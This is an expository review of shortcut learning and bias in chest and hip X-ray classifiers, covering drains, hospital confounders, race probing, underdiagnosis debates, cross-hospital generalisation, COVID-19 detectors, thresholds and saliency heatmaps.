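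Tests of commercial software have examined the effect of pneumothorax size more than the effect of drains. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a test of four commercial programs on X-rays from 2,040 patients, which found that the programs were significantly less sensitive to small pneumothoraces. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT scans as the reference standard, which is better than another reading of the same X-ray. But the researchers left out 22 of the 136 lungs with a pneumothorax because doctors had inserted a tube between the CT scan and the X-ray. They reasonably excluded these lungs because the scan no longer matched the X-ray, but this removed some of the cases that a study of drains would need. Neither test separates the effect of a drain from the effect of size. Drains still matter in practice for these products, since *Impact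 of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the known causes of false alarms. A manufacturer could show how much they matter by publishing the false alarm rate among patients who have a drain and no pneumothorax, at the threshold the product uses.

### Hospital routine in hip X-rays

A drain is easy to label because it is visible on the X-ray. Other signs of care appear mainly in the hospital's records, such as the scanner used, the department that ordered the X-ray and whether the doctor marked the order as urgent. Badgeley and colleagues studied these signs in hip X-rays and found that their network's AUROC fell to chance when they matched on both patient and hospital variables.

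Sensitivity stayed at about 75% because every version of the test set contained the same 207 fractures and the best threshold hardly moved. Specificity fell from 77% when the researchers picked the patients without fractures at random to 66% after matching on age and sex, 55% after matching on all the personal variables and 37% after adding the hospital variables. The network therefore raised more false alarms when the patients without fractures had circumstances similar to those of the fracture patients, as it would if it scored patients by their circumstances.

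The images contained the necessary information. From the same image features, the team could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and urgent orders with an AUROC of 0.79. Across the whole dataset, 15 of the 19 personal and hospital variables were significantly associated with fracture.

The hip study is relevant to chest X-rays because the problem probably comes from hospital routine, which is much the same for both. Doctors send patients they are worried about to particular departments and machines, and mark their orders as urgent. Researchers also train chest and hip networks in the same way, on whole images with labels from reports. Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public collections of the time lacked the scanner and hospital records needed to repeat their test. MIMIC-CXR's linked records would now allow researchers to repeat at least part of the test.

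The size of the fall may not carry over to chest networks, though. The team had shrunk its images heavily, whereas the Australian hip network, whose performance held up after matching, first located the hip joint and then processed that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Australian network's labels were also partly checked by hand, and all its patients came from emergency departments, so their care varied less. As with the Munich pneumothorax network, the more reliable model was one that its developers had directed to the relevant part of the image, but several other things also differed.

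### Wires in normal and abnormal X-rays

Drain studies can test only the signs that researchers think to label. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find such signs without choosing them in advance. They had OpenFlamingo-4B, a small general-purpose model that answers in text about images, classify 400 CheXpert X-rays as normal or abnormal, then looked for the visual concepts that affected its answers.

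Their method has three steps. A separate image-and-text model scores how well each of about 10,000 English words fits each X-ray. For each word, a regression then finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that best predicts those scores. Finally, the researchers calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the answer:

ψ*ₖ* = (1/*N*) Σ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ

Here *v*ₖ is the direction for word *k*, *a*ᵢ is the model's activation for image *i*, *S* is the log-probability of the answer under study, and *N* is the number of images. A value far from zero means the model's answer is sensitive to the concept.

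One of the top concepts was "wiring". The X-rays that matched it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because the wires reveal that a doctor thought the patient was ill. That seems right for heart-monitor leads but is less clear for pacemakers, since a person could reasonably call an X-ray showing a pacemaker abnormal.

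In tests with artificial images, the team trained models to treat a feature as evidence against the answer, then tested them on images where the feature went with the answer. The method got the direction of the effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a simpler method based on correlations. But its concept labels can be misleading: in photographs of skin, "hair" turned out to mean scalps. For skin, the team checked a finding directly by painting purple dots on images and measuring the change in the model's answers. They didn't add or remove wires in the chest X-rays, so the "wiring" result is promising but still needs that experiment.

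## Whether models can tell race, sex, scanner and hospital from an image

Janizek and colleagues searched a model's internal activations for any concept that affected its answers. In a simpler and much more common test, called probing, researchers pick one attribute, such as the patient's race or the scanner, and try to predict it from a model's activations. They nearly always succeed with chest X-ray networks. Showing that a network uses the attribute to diagnose disease requires separate evidence, though some papers treat successful probing as that evidence.

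### How a probe works

The last layer of a disease classifier computes its score as a weighted sum, *w* · *h*, of the features *h* that the earlier layers extract from the image. Researchers probe the classifier for race by freezing the earlier layers and replacing the last layer with a new one, with weights *v*, trained to predict race from *v* · *h*. If the new layer can predict race for patients outside its training data, *h* contains information about race.

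Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, used a probe to predict patients' race from a DenseNet-121 they had trained to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR. The probe distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.86, White patients with 0.84 and Asian patients with 0.80. They concluded that networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

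The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. Suppose a network has two features, *f* + *r* and *f* − *r*, where *f* measures fluid in the chest and *r* is something associated with race. If the last layer computes the disease score by adding the two features, it gets 2*f*, so *r* has no effect on the score. A probe can still recover *r* exactly by subtracting the second feature from the first, which gives 2*r*.

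Glocker, Jones and colleagues made this objection to the race probe in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They argue that when two tasks only share features, a model may be safe to use even though a probe of its features succeeds. They distinguish this from the case where the tasks' answers are also correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other.

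A patient's race can be predicted from a network's image features even if the network hasn't learned about disease. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed six networks on MIMIC-CXR, four of which had trained on general images such as photographs. The AUROC for telling Black from White patients ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Even the lowest score was far above chance, so the probe mostly shows that the X-rays contain information about race and that ordinary image features preserve it.

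### Training networks to recognise race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), the published version of *Reading Race*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained whole networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was about 0.98 for each of the Asian, Black and White patient groups. Networks trained at one hospital and tested at another had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. The result attracted a lot of attention because radiologists generally believe they cannot see a patient's race on an X-ray.

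The team then looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, the disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.96. Networks still recognised race after a filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. In the preprint, a network that received only the top left ninth of each image had an AUROC of 0.87 for White patients against the rest, compared with about 0.91 when one ninth was removed instead.

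Training on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease rates across the groups did lower the AUROC substantially, to 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the label-only test implies, although the balanced training set may also have been much smaller.

The paper acknowledges that it didn't establish any new gap in diagnostic accuracy between races, but it says that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. That inference combines its finding that models can recognize race with earlier studies of diagnostic errors.

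### Gaps in error rates between groups

The most influential of those studies was *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three combined. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for the label "No Finding", which is the share of patients with a finding whom the network classifies as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still in groups that combined two of these characteristics.

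The same groups had fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which the network labels a healthy patient as diseased. Seyyed-Kalantari's team argued that this pattern pointed to selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would have raised both kinds of error.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that ordinary differences between patient groups would produce the same pattern. The underdiagnosis study used one threshold for everybody, so in a younger and healthier group, more of the sick patients will cross the threshold for "No Finding" and fewer of the healthy ones will fall below it. A shared threshold shifted the edema errors between Wang and colleagues' risk groups in much the same way. In CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 are labeled "No Finding", compared with 15% and 21%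 of those under 40.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argued that biased labels can make a fair network look unfair. Suppose 100 patients in a neglected group have a disease and radiologists miss it in 20 of them. A perfect network would find all 100 cases. If the radiologists' readings are used as labels, the test would count 20 of those correct answers as errors and give a perfect score to a network that copied the radiologists.

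This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. The perfect network's 20 apparent errors would look like overdiagnosis of the neglected group, whereas they found underdiagnosis. Differences in age and disease prevalence are better candidate explanations.

Glocker's team tested those candidates on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR by resampling the test patients until the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' X-rays are labelled "No Finding", compared with 29% of White patients', and 16% show a pleural effusion, compared with 27% of White patients'. Black patients are also about five years younger on average. Resampling removed only part of the gaps in error rates. The rest could come from the networks, the labels or some difference that the resampling didn't cover.

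### Image settings as a route to race

Networks could also recognise race from how hospital staff take the X-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings affect race recognition and that correcting for them reduces the underdiagnosis gap.

A probe could predict race from a network's features, and the network's error rates could differ by race, even if the network doesn't use race to predict disease. If one group has bedside X-rays more often, a probe can partly infer race from the look of a bedside film. That look might also raise the disease score, because bedside patients tend to be sicker. A developer who tried to erase race from the features would then be targeting race when the unequal error rates come from the network's response to bedside films.

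*RadDiff* (2026), which describes a tool that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words, similarly concludes that race recognition depends largely on non-biological cues. The tool's developers trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, then compared the images it classified with more than 95% confidence. But choosing the most confident cases exaggerates whatever the network relies on, and describing a cue doesn't show how far accuracy would fall without it.

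Gichoya and colleagues had thought this explanation insufficient, because their networks worked at other hospitals and when trained on images from a single type of equipment. These results rule out a quirk of one hospital or machine, but not habits that American hospitals share, such as which patients staff X-ray in bed. By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and transferred poorly to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other known differences between the patients.

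### Changing how strongly a network encodes age or race

Researchers can test whether a network's encoding of an attribute affects its errors by changing the encoding and checking whether the errors change too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) did this in four steps for age and pleural effusion on ChestX-ray14.

1. They trained a network to detect effusion, froze it and trained a probe to predict the patient's age. The probe was off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the mean age for everyone was off by 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4.
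2. They measured how the network's error rates changed with age. Among patients with effusion, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from age whether the network reports one, and they did the same among patients without effusion. The average size of the two slopes is a measure called separation, with 0 meaning no trend. A separation of *s* corresponds to a change in performance by a factor of about *e*^(10*s*) per decade of life, so 0.02 means about 22%.
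3. They retrained the network with a second output that predicts age from the same features, and multiplied that output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one weakens the encoding. With 25 factors and five runs of each, they had 125 networks.
4. They dropped networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the rank correlation between the probe's age error and the separation. A negative correlation means that networks that encode age less are fairer, which the team takes as evidence of a shortcut.

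For this test, the team defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. By that definition, using age is not a shortcut if it improves performance considerably.

They checked the method by removing some training patients to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker.

| Training data | Mean age gap, with and without effusion | AUROC | Correlation | *p* |
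|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Link removed | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test gave the expected answer each time. The experiment is also the clearest evidence that a probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe detects. Brown and colleagues selected networks from the last two rows whose probes predicted age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained without the link and by 47% in those trained with the stronger link.

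On CheXpert, the team tested whether networks that detect enlarged hearts rely on race. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (a correlation of 0.47, positive here because a higher probe AUROC means stronger encoding), and some of the fairer networks were just as accurate. This is better evidence than any probe result that a chest X-ray network uses race, or something closely tied to it. All the networks were tested on the same patients, so differences between the patient groups can't explain why the fairness gap varied between networks.

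The test does not measure how much harm a shortcut causes, and its result can depend on small differences. In a skin-disease model, the correlation for age and acne was −0.18 (*p* = 0.07), which the team interprets as no clear shortcut, while they interpret the −0.22 from the original effusion data as a shortcut. If they had trained more networks, the acne result might well have counted as a shortcut too. Changing the training signal for age may also alter other features that correlate with age.

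*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test of whether a disease network uses information about sex. It checks whether the same image regions rank as important for the disease network and for a network trained to recognise sex. The test data include CheXpert images in which sex and effusion are correlated.

### Removing attributes from MIMIC-CXR features

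Kim and colleagues compared many more attributes, using 230,697 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a network's features from the characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new disease classifier on what remained. The fall in AUROC shows how much the linear classifier had depended on the part they removed. These are averages over six networks and ten findings:

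| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the 24 characteristics, the one easiest to read from the features made almost no difference to diagnosis, while heart failure, which was harder to read, made the most. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much diagnostic performance fell.

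Part of that relationship follows from the method. Suppose a classifier responds only to fluid in the lungs. Patients with heart failure have more fluid, so a regression on heart failure will pick out the fluid feature, and subtracting it will remove real evidence of edema. The fall for heart failure is therefore not proof of a shortcut. The near-zero results for sex and race are easier to interpret, but they apply only to linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, and a full classifier that combines features in more complicated ways might use what was left. The team repeated the test on five of the characteristics with a nonlinear removal method and found the same ranking, with sex and race still lowest.

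Performance gaps between groups were only weakly related to these measures. Disease AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, many times the drop in AUROC when the team removed race. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between the sexes or between age groups. This suggests that audits of models on MIMIC-CXR should start with the illnesses most strongly tied to the finding rather than the attributes that a probe detects best.

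### Fairness at new hospitals

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks to detect "No Finding", enlarged heart, effusion and pneumothorax, then measured how strongly each encoded age, race and sex. The networks that encoded these attributes most strongly also tended to have the largest gaps in performance between groups. Methods that closed the gaps on data from the original hospitals often failed to do so at other hospitals, where networks that encoded demographics less tended to be fairer. In MIT's article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients.

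The association between encoding and gaps helps in choosing among models, but it has more than one possible cause. When a disease depends strongly on age, a network may encode age more strongly because the signs of the disease are also signs of age. Its error rates may also differ between age groups because the disease is more common in older patients. In Kim's comparison, the network tied for the greatest dependence on race had the smallest racial gap.

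In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports without disease labels. They probed it on 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by age, sex and race, and asked three radiologists to guess the same attributes. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but only slightly better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model because the probe was trained to predict the attribute and the radiologists were not. With text prompts instead of a trained probe, CheXzero scored lower, though still mostly above chance.

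CheXzero also had larger gaps in missed diagnoses than radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The paper reports *p*-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a rank test on 666 images could not produce. They probably come from comparing repeated resamples of the same images, which would greatly overstate the certainty. Only about 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, so a random set of 666 would contain about 36. The gaps on MIMIC-CXR were measured on far more patients. The false positive rate for "No Finding" there differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, but Bernhardt and colleagues' objection about a single threshold applies to this result too.

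CheXzero, which was trained without disease labels, had smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR than a conventional network of similar accuracy, but generally larger gaps on data from other hospitals. Training without disease labels therefore did not clearly make the model fairer or less fair.

Researchers can probe for the source of an image in the same way. Badgeley and colleagues probed for the scanner used to take hip X-rays, and pneumonia networks can recognise the hospital. There is less evidence for vision-language models. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) probed frozen image features on OpenI, a public collection without hospital labels. They could predict which folder an image came from, but they do not equate folders with hospitals. Of three ways to suppress this information, the most effective also reduced accuracy on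 the medical task the most.

Some of the paper's other results cast doubt on its experiments. In one supplementary table, thirteen networks have average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 across CheXpert's fourteen labels, which is no better than guessing. The main text, however, reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for transfer to CheXpert on a smaller set of labels.

### What a positive probe justifies

A positive probe shows that a network could be using a shortcut, because its features contain the necessary information. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change something and see whether the diagnoses change. Badgeley's probe identified the scanner perfectly, which became worrying because the hip network performed no better than chance after matching on hospital and patient variables. Brown's test gives similar grounds for concern about race and enlarged hearts on CheXpert,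 but on MIMIC-CXR Kim and colleagues found almost no linear dependence on race across ten findings.

A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a model's features contain no information about sex or race, since Kim's small neural network recovered both from features that no longer encoded either linearly. A successful probe also doesn't show which of several correlated attributes matters. If race, bedside films and heart failure are correlated in a hospital's data, a probe for any one of them can succeed because of the others.

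## Testing classifiers at other hospitals

In an external test, researchers run a classifier on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Many confounders differ between hospitals, so an external test can expose a shortcut. A network that uses ward lettering such as "MICU" to predict edema should lose AUROC where X-rays carry no such letters. A network that detects fluid in the lungs should keep more of its AUROC, because the fluid looks much the same at any hospital.

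The test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Doctors at both hospitals put drains into patients with a pneumothorax, so a network that relies on drains may do just as well at the second hospital. A drop in AUROC also doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut. A network that uses only signs of disease will lose AUROC if the new patients are harder to classify, or if the new hospital's radiologists use words differently in their reports.

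### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland (the source of ChestX-ray14), Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained DenseNet-121 on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing. They knew of no earlier study that had tested a neural network for radiology on another hospital's data.

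| Training data | AUROC at NIH | At Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | At Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai alone did significantly worse at the other hospital. Their scores also fell at Indiana. Those drops were not significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals there extend about 0.08 in each direction.

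The highest AUROC, 0.931, is high in large part because the test set pools patients from both hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a positive pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, in nearly three quarters of the positive–negative pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right, and it had an AUROC of 0.861. When tested on each hospital separately, the network trained on both did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone.

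That network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana is therefore weak evidence that it lost any diagnostic skill, since 0.815 is higher than its score within either training hospital. Pooling the two hospitals had inflated the 0.931. It inflated even the score of the network trained only at Mount Sinai, which scored higher on the two hospitals together than on either one.

The team trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians often place a metal token in the corner of the film to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

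As with any probe, showing that the hospital can be recognised from an X-ray doesn't prove that a pneumonia network uses that information. Zech and colleagues tested whether it does by building five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
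|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the networks must have learned which hospital had the higher rate in their training data. If networks rated Mount Sinai films as more likely to show pneumonia regardless of training data, the score should have risen when Mount Sinai had more pneumonia and fallen when NIH did. None of the gain carried over to Indiana. The imbalance may also have made the networks worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap.

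A network can also learn shortcuts when it is trained and tested at a single hospital. One network correctly identified the department for every bedside X-ray in a Mount Sinai test set, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Using the scanner to predict pneumonia would raise a network's score even on new Mount Sinai patients, because they would pass through the same two departments.

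### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then separates the two classes perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays from an online repository, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negatives from ChestX-ray14.

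The networks did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from one region and one research group. These networks also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on the other dataset. However, the Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

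DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the fall. Simpler networks did no better, so excess complexity wasn't the cause. Inconsistent labels were a more serious possibility, because images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The team therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes shortcuts a much more likely cause than different definitions of the disease.

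To find the shortcuts, they made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected the score. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also trained an image-generating network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the whiteness of the lungs, so the X-rays did contain real signs of disease that a classifier could learn, but it also changed the markers and borders.

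Then they edited the images to see whether these features changed the diagnosis. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative patient and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. The increase multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from single examples, but the edits show that the networks responded to features unrelated to the lungs.

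Some shortcuts could also have worked on the Spanish dataset. Positive and negative patients differed in positioning in both datasets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, also worked on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a detector can gain from recognising sex in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. The half of that performance lost on the Spanish dataset is solid evidence for part of their claim. For the rest, the researchers showed that shared shortcuts were available but didn't measure how much the networks gained from them.

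Zech and colleagues had already warned that a network using bedside scanners or chest drains as a shortcut might generalise well and still be of little use to a doctor.

### Why AUROC can rise at a new hospital

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested two networks trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection: DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image as a grid of patches. The external test sets were 720 frontal X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the external labels, while software had extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from reports.

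| Comparison | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH to Stanford | 8 | 0.857 to 0.824 | 0.844 to 0.803 |
| NIH to Hanoi | 10 | 0.829 to 0.893 | 0.817 to 0.886 |

Chapagai and colleagues attribute the rise to cleaner labels. The network is unlikely to be better at reading X-rays of Vietnamese patients than those of the American patients it trained on. A panel of radiologists would probably mark an effusion that the NIH label omits, so a network that detects it would no longer be counted as wrong. The size of the rise is plausible, because the models that Fytas and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR also scored about 0.1 higher for effusion on image labels than on report labels.

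The patients in Hanoi may also have been easier to classify. All the Hanoi X-rays are of adults facing the detector, the standard position for people well enough to stand. At NIH, 38% of the test X-rays were taken from the front, as most bedside X-rays are. At Stanford, the share was 84% among X-rays with a recorded position. A network could therefore lose some accuracy in Hanoi because of shortcuts and still score higher there.

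The choice of metric can add to the effect. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, every entry scored higher on 79 external images from NIH than on the internal test set. The competition used mean average precision, which tends to be higher for common findings, and 35% of the external images showed scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The organisers warn against attributing the difference to the hospital alone.

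The share of X-rays labelled positive for a given finding commonly differs widely between collections. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that 27% of X-rays in CheXpert are labelled positive for edema, compared with 13% in MIMIC-CXR and 2% in ChestX-ray14. These differences partly reflect how ill the patients were and partly how the X-rays were labelled.

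Two hospitals can differ in their mix of images, P(*X*), and in how often disease occurs, P(*Y*). They can also differ in P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of a label given the image. This is called a concept shift, and it means the same image is more likely to get a positive label at one hospital than at the other. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that reweighting and similar methods can often partly correct for the first two differences, but that ordinary methods can't guarantee good performance after a concept shift.

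Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that the main problem for chest X-rays is concept shift, where hospitals define the same finding differently. They trained networks on four large public collections and tested each on the others. Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best, while pneumonia and fracture often did badly. They reason that unfamiliar-looking images alone wouldn't explain why more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest varied so much. In some cases, two networks agreed with each other but not with the test hospital's labels, as one would expect from concept shift.

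The argument makes inconsistent labels a likely cause of the drop in performance, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. Performance on subtle findings such as pneumonia may also fall more when the images look different. A shortcut that fails at a new hospital is formally a concept shift too, because the letters "MICU" in an image no longer imply the same chance of edema.

Whether a hospital should train a network on its own data depends on which cause is larger. Cohen and colleagues advise against it, since any gain may come from copying local biases. Zhang advises hospitals to do the opposite. Local training will improve agreement with local labels whichever cause is larger. Testing whether it improves diagnosis requires labels that don't depend on local habits, such as labels from CT scans or a panel of outside radiologists.

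Some researchers try to estimate how much each cause contributes to a drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how a model that outlines structures in medical images would perform if, for example, the annotation rules changed but the scanner stayed the same. Applying this method to chest X-ray classifiers would require records of scanners and labelling rules that most public collections lack.

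### Thresholds at a new hospital

The classifiers failed at Stanford much more badly than their AUROCs suggested. Chapagai and colleagues chose an operating point for each finding on NIH data and kept it for the external tests. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases and ViT-B/16 found none. Both networks still usually ranked patients with edema above those without it, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76, respectively.

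If every score at the new hospital drops by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but fewer patients reach the old threshold. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread at both hospitals, the fall in sensitivity implies that edema patients at Stanford scored about 2.2 standard deviations lower on average than those at NIH.

A different rate of edema can't by itself explain the lower sensitivity, since sensitivity is measured only on patients who have edema. Those patients' images must have received lower scores, perhaps because the hospitals process X-rays differently or because Stanford's panel accepted milder cases as edema. A shortcut that worked only at NIH could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

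Sensitivity for other findings changed by different amounts and in different directions. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136 at Stanford, while ViT-B/16's for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700. A hospital therefore can't fix the problem by lowering every threshold by the same amount. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample before using a network.

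Vision-language models have shown the same weakness in tests of tuberculosis screening. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) set thresholds to give 95% sensitivity on one dataset, then applied them to others. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or higher in only 4 of 16 cases. In one of those four, specificity was 0.354, so the model flagged almost two thirds of the people without tuberculosis.

### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

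Some products show a heatmap beside each prediction, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the network responded to the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could identify wrong predictions at a new hospital. They mainly used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contributed most to a score.

Radiologists outlined 520 findings at Stanford. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, marked one inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

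The team then calculated an "enrichment" for each heatmap:

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (chest's share of the image)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, *E* is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1. If heatmaps could be used to spot errors, correct alarms should have higher enrichment than false ones. The table shows the AUROC for separating DenseNet-121's correct alarms from its false alarms by enrichment and, for comparison, by the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold.

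| Test images | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At NIH and Stanford, enrichment was no better than guessing. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding it to an error detector that the team had fitted on NIH data made the detector worse there. In the NIH data, after adjusting for confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among false alarms, so the detector counted them as evidence of an error, when in Hanoi they were evidence that the classifier was correct. Across both networks and all three test sets, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to this detector.

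Confidence was more useful than enrichment for filtering out false alarms, but it was far from reliable. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

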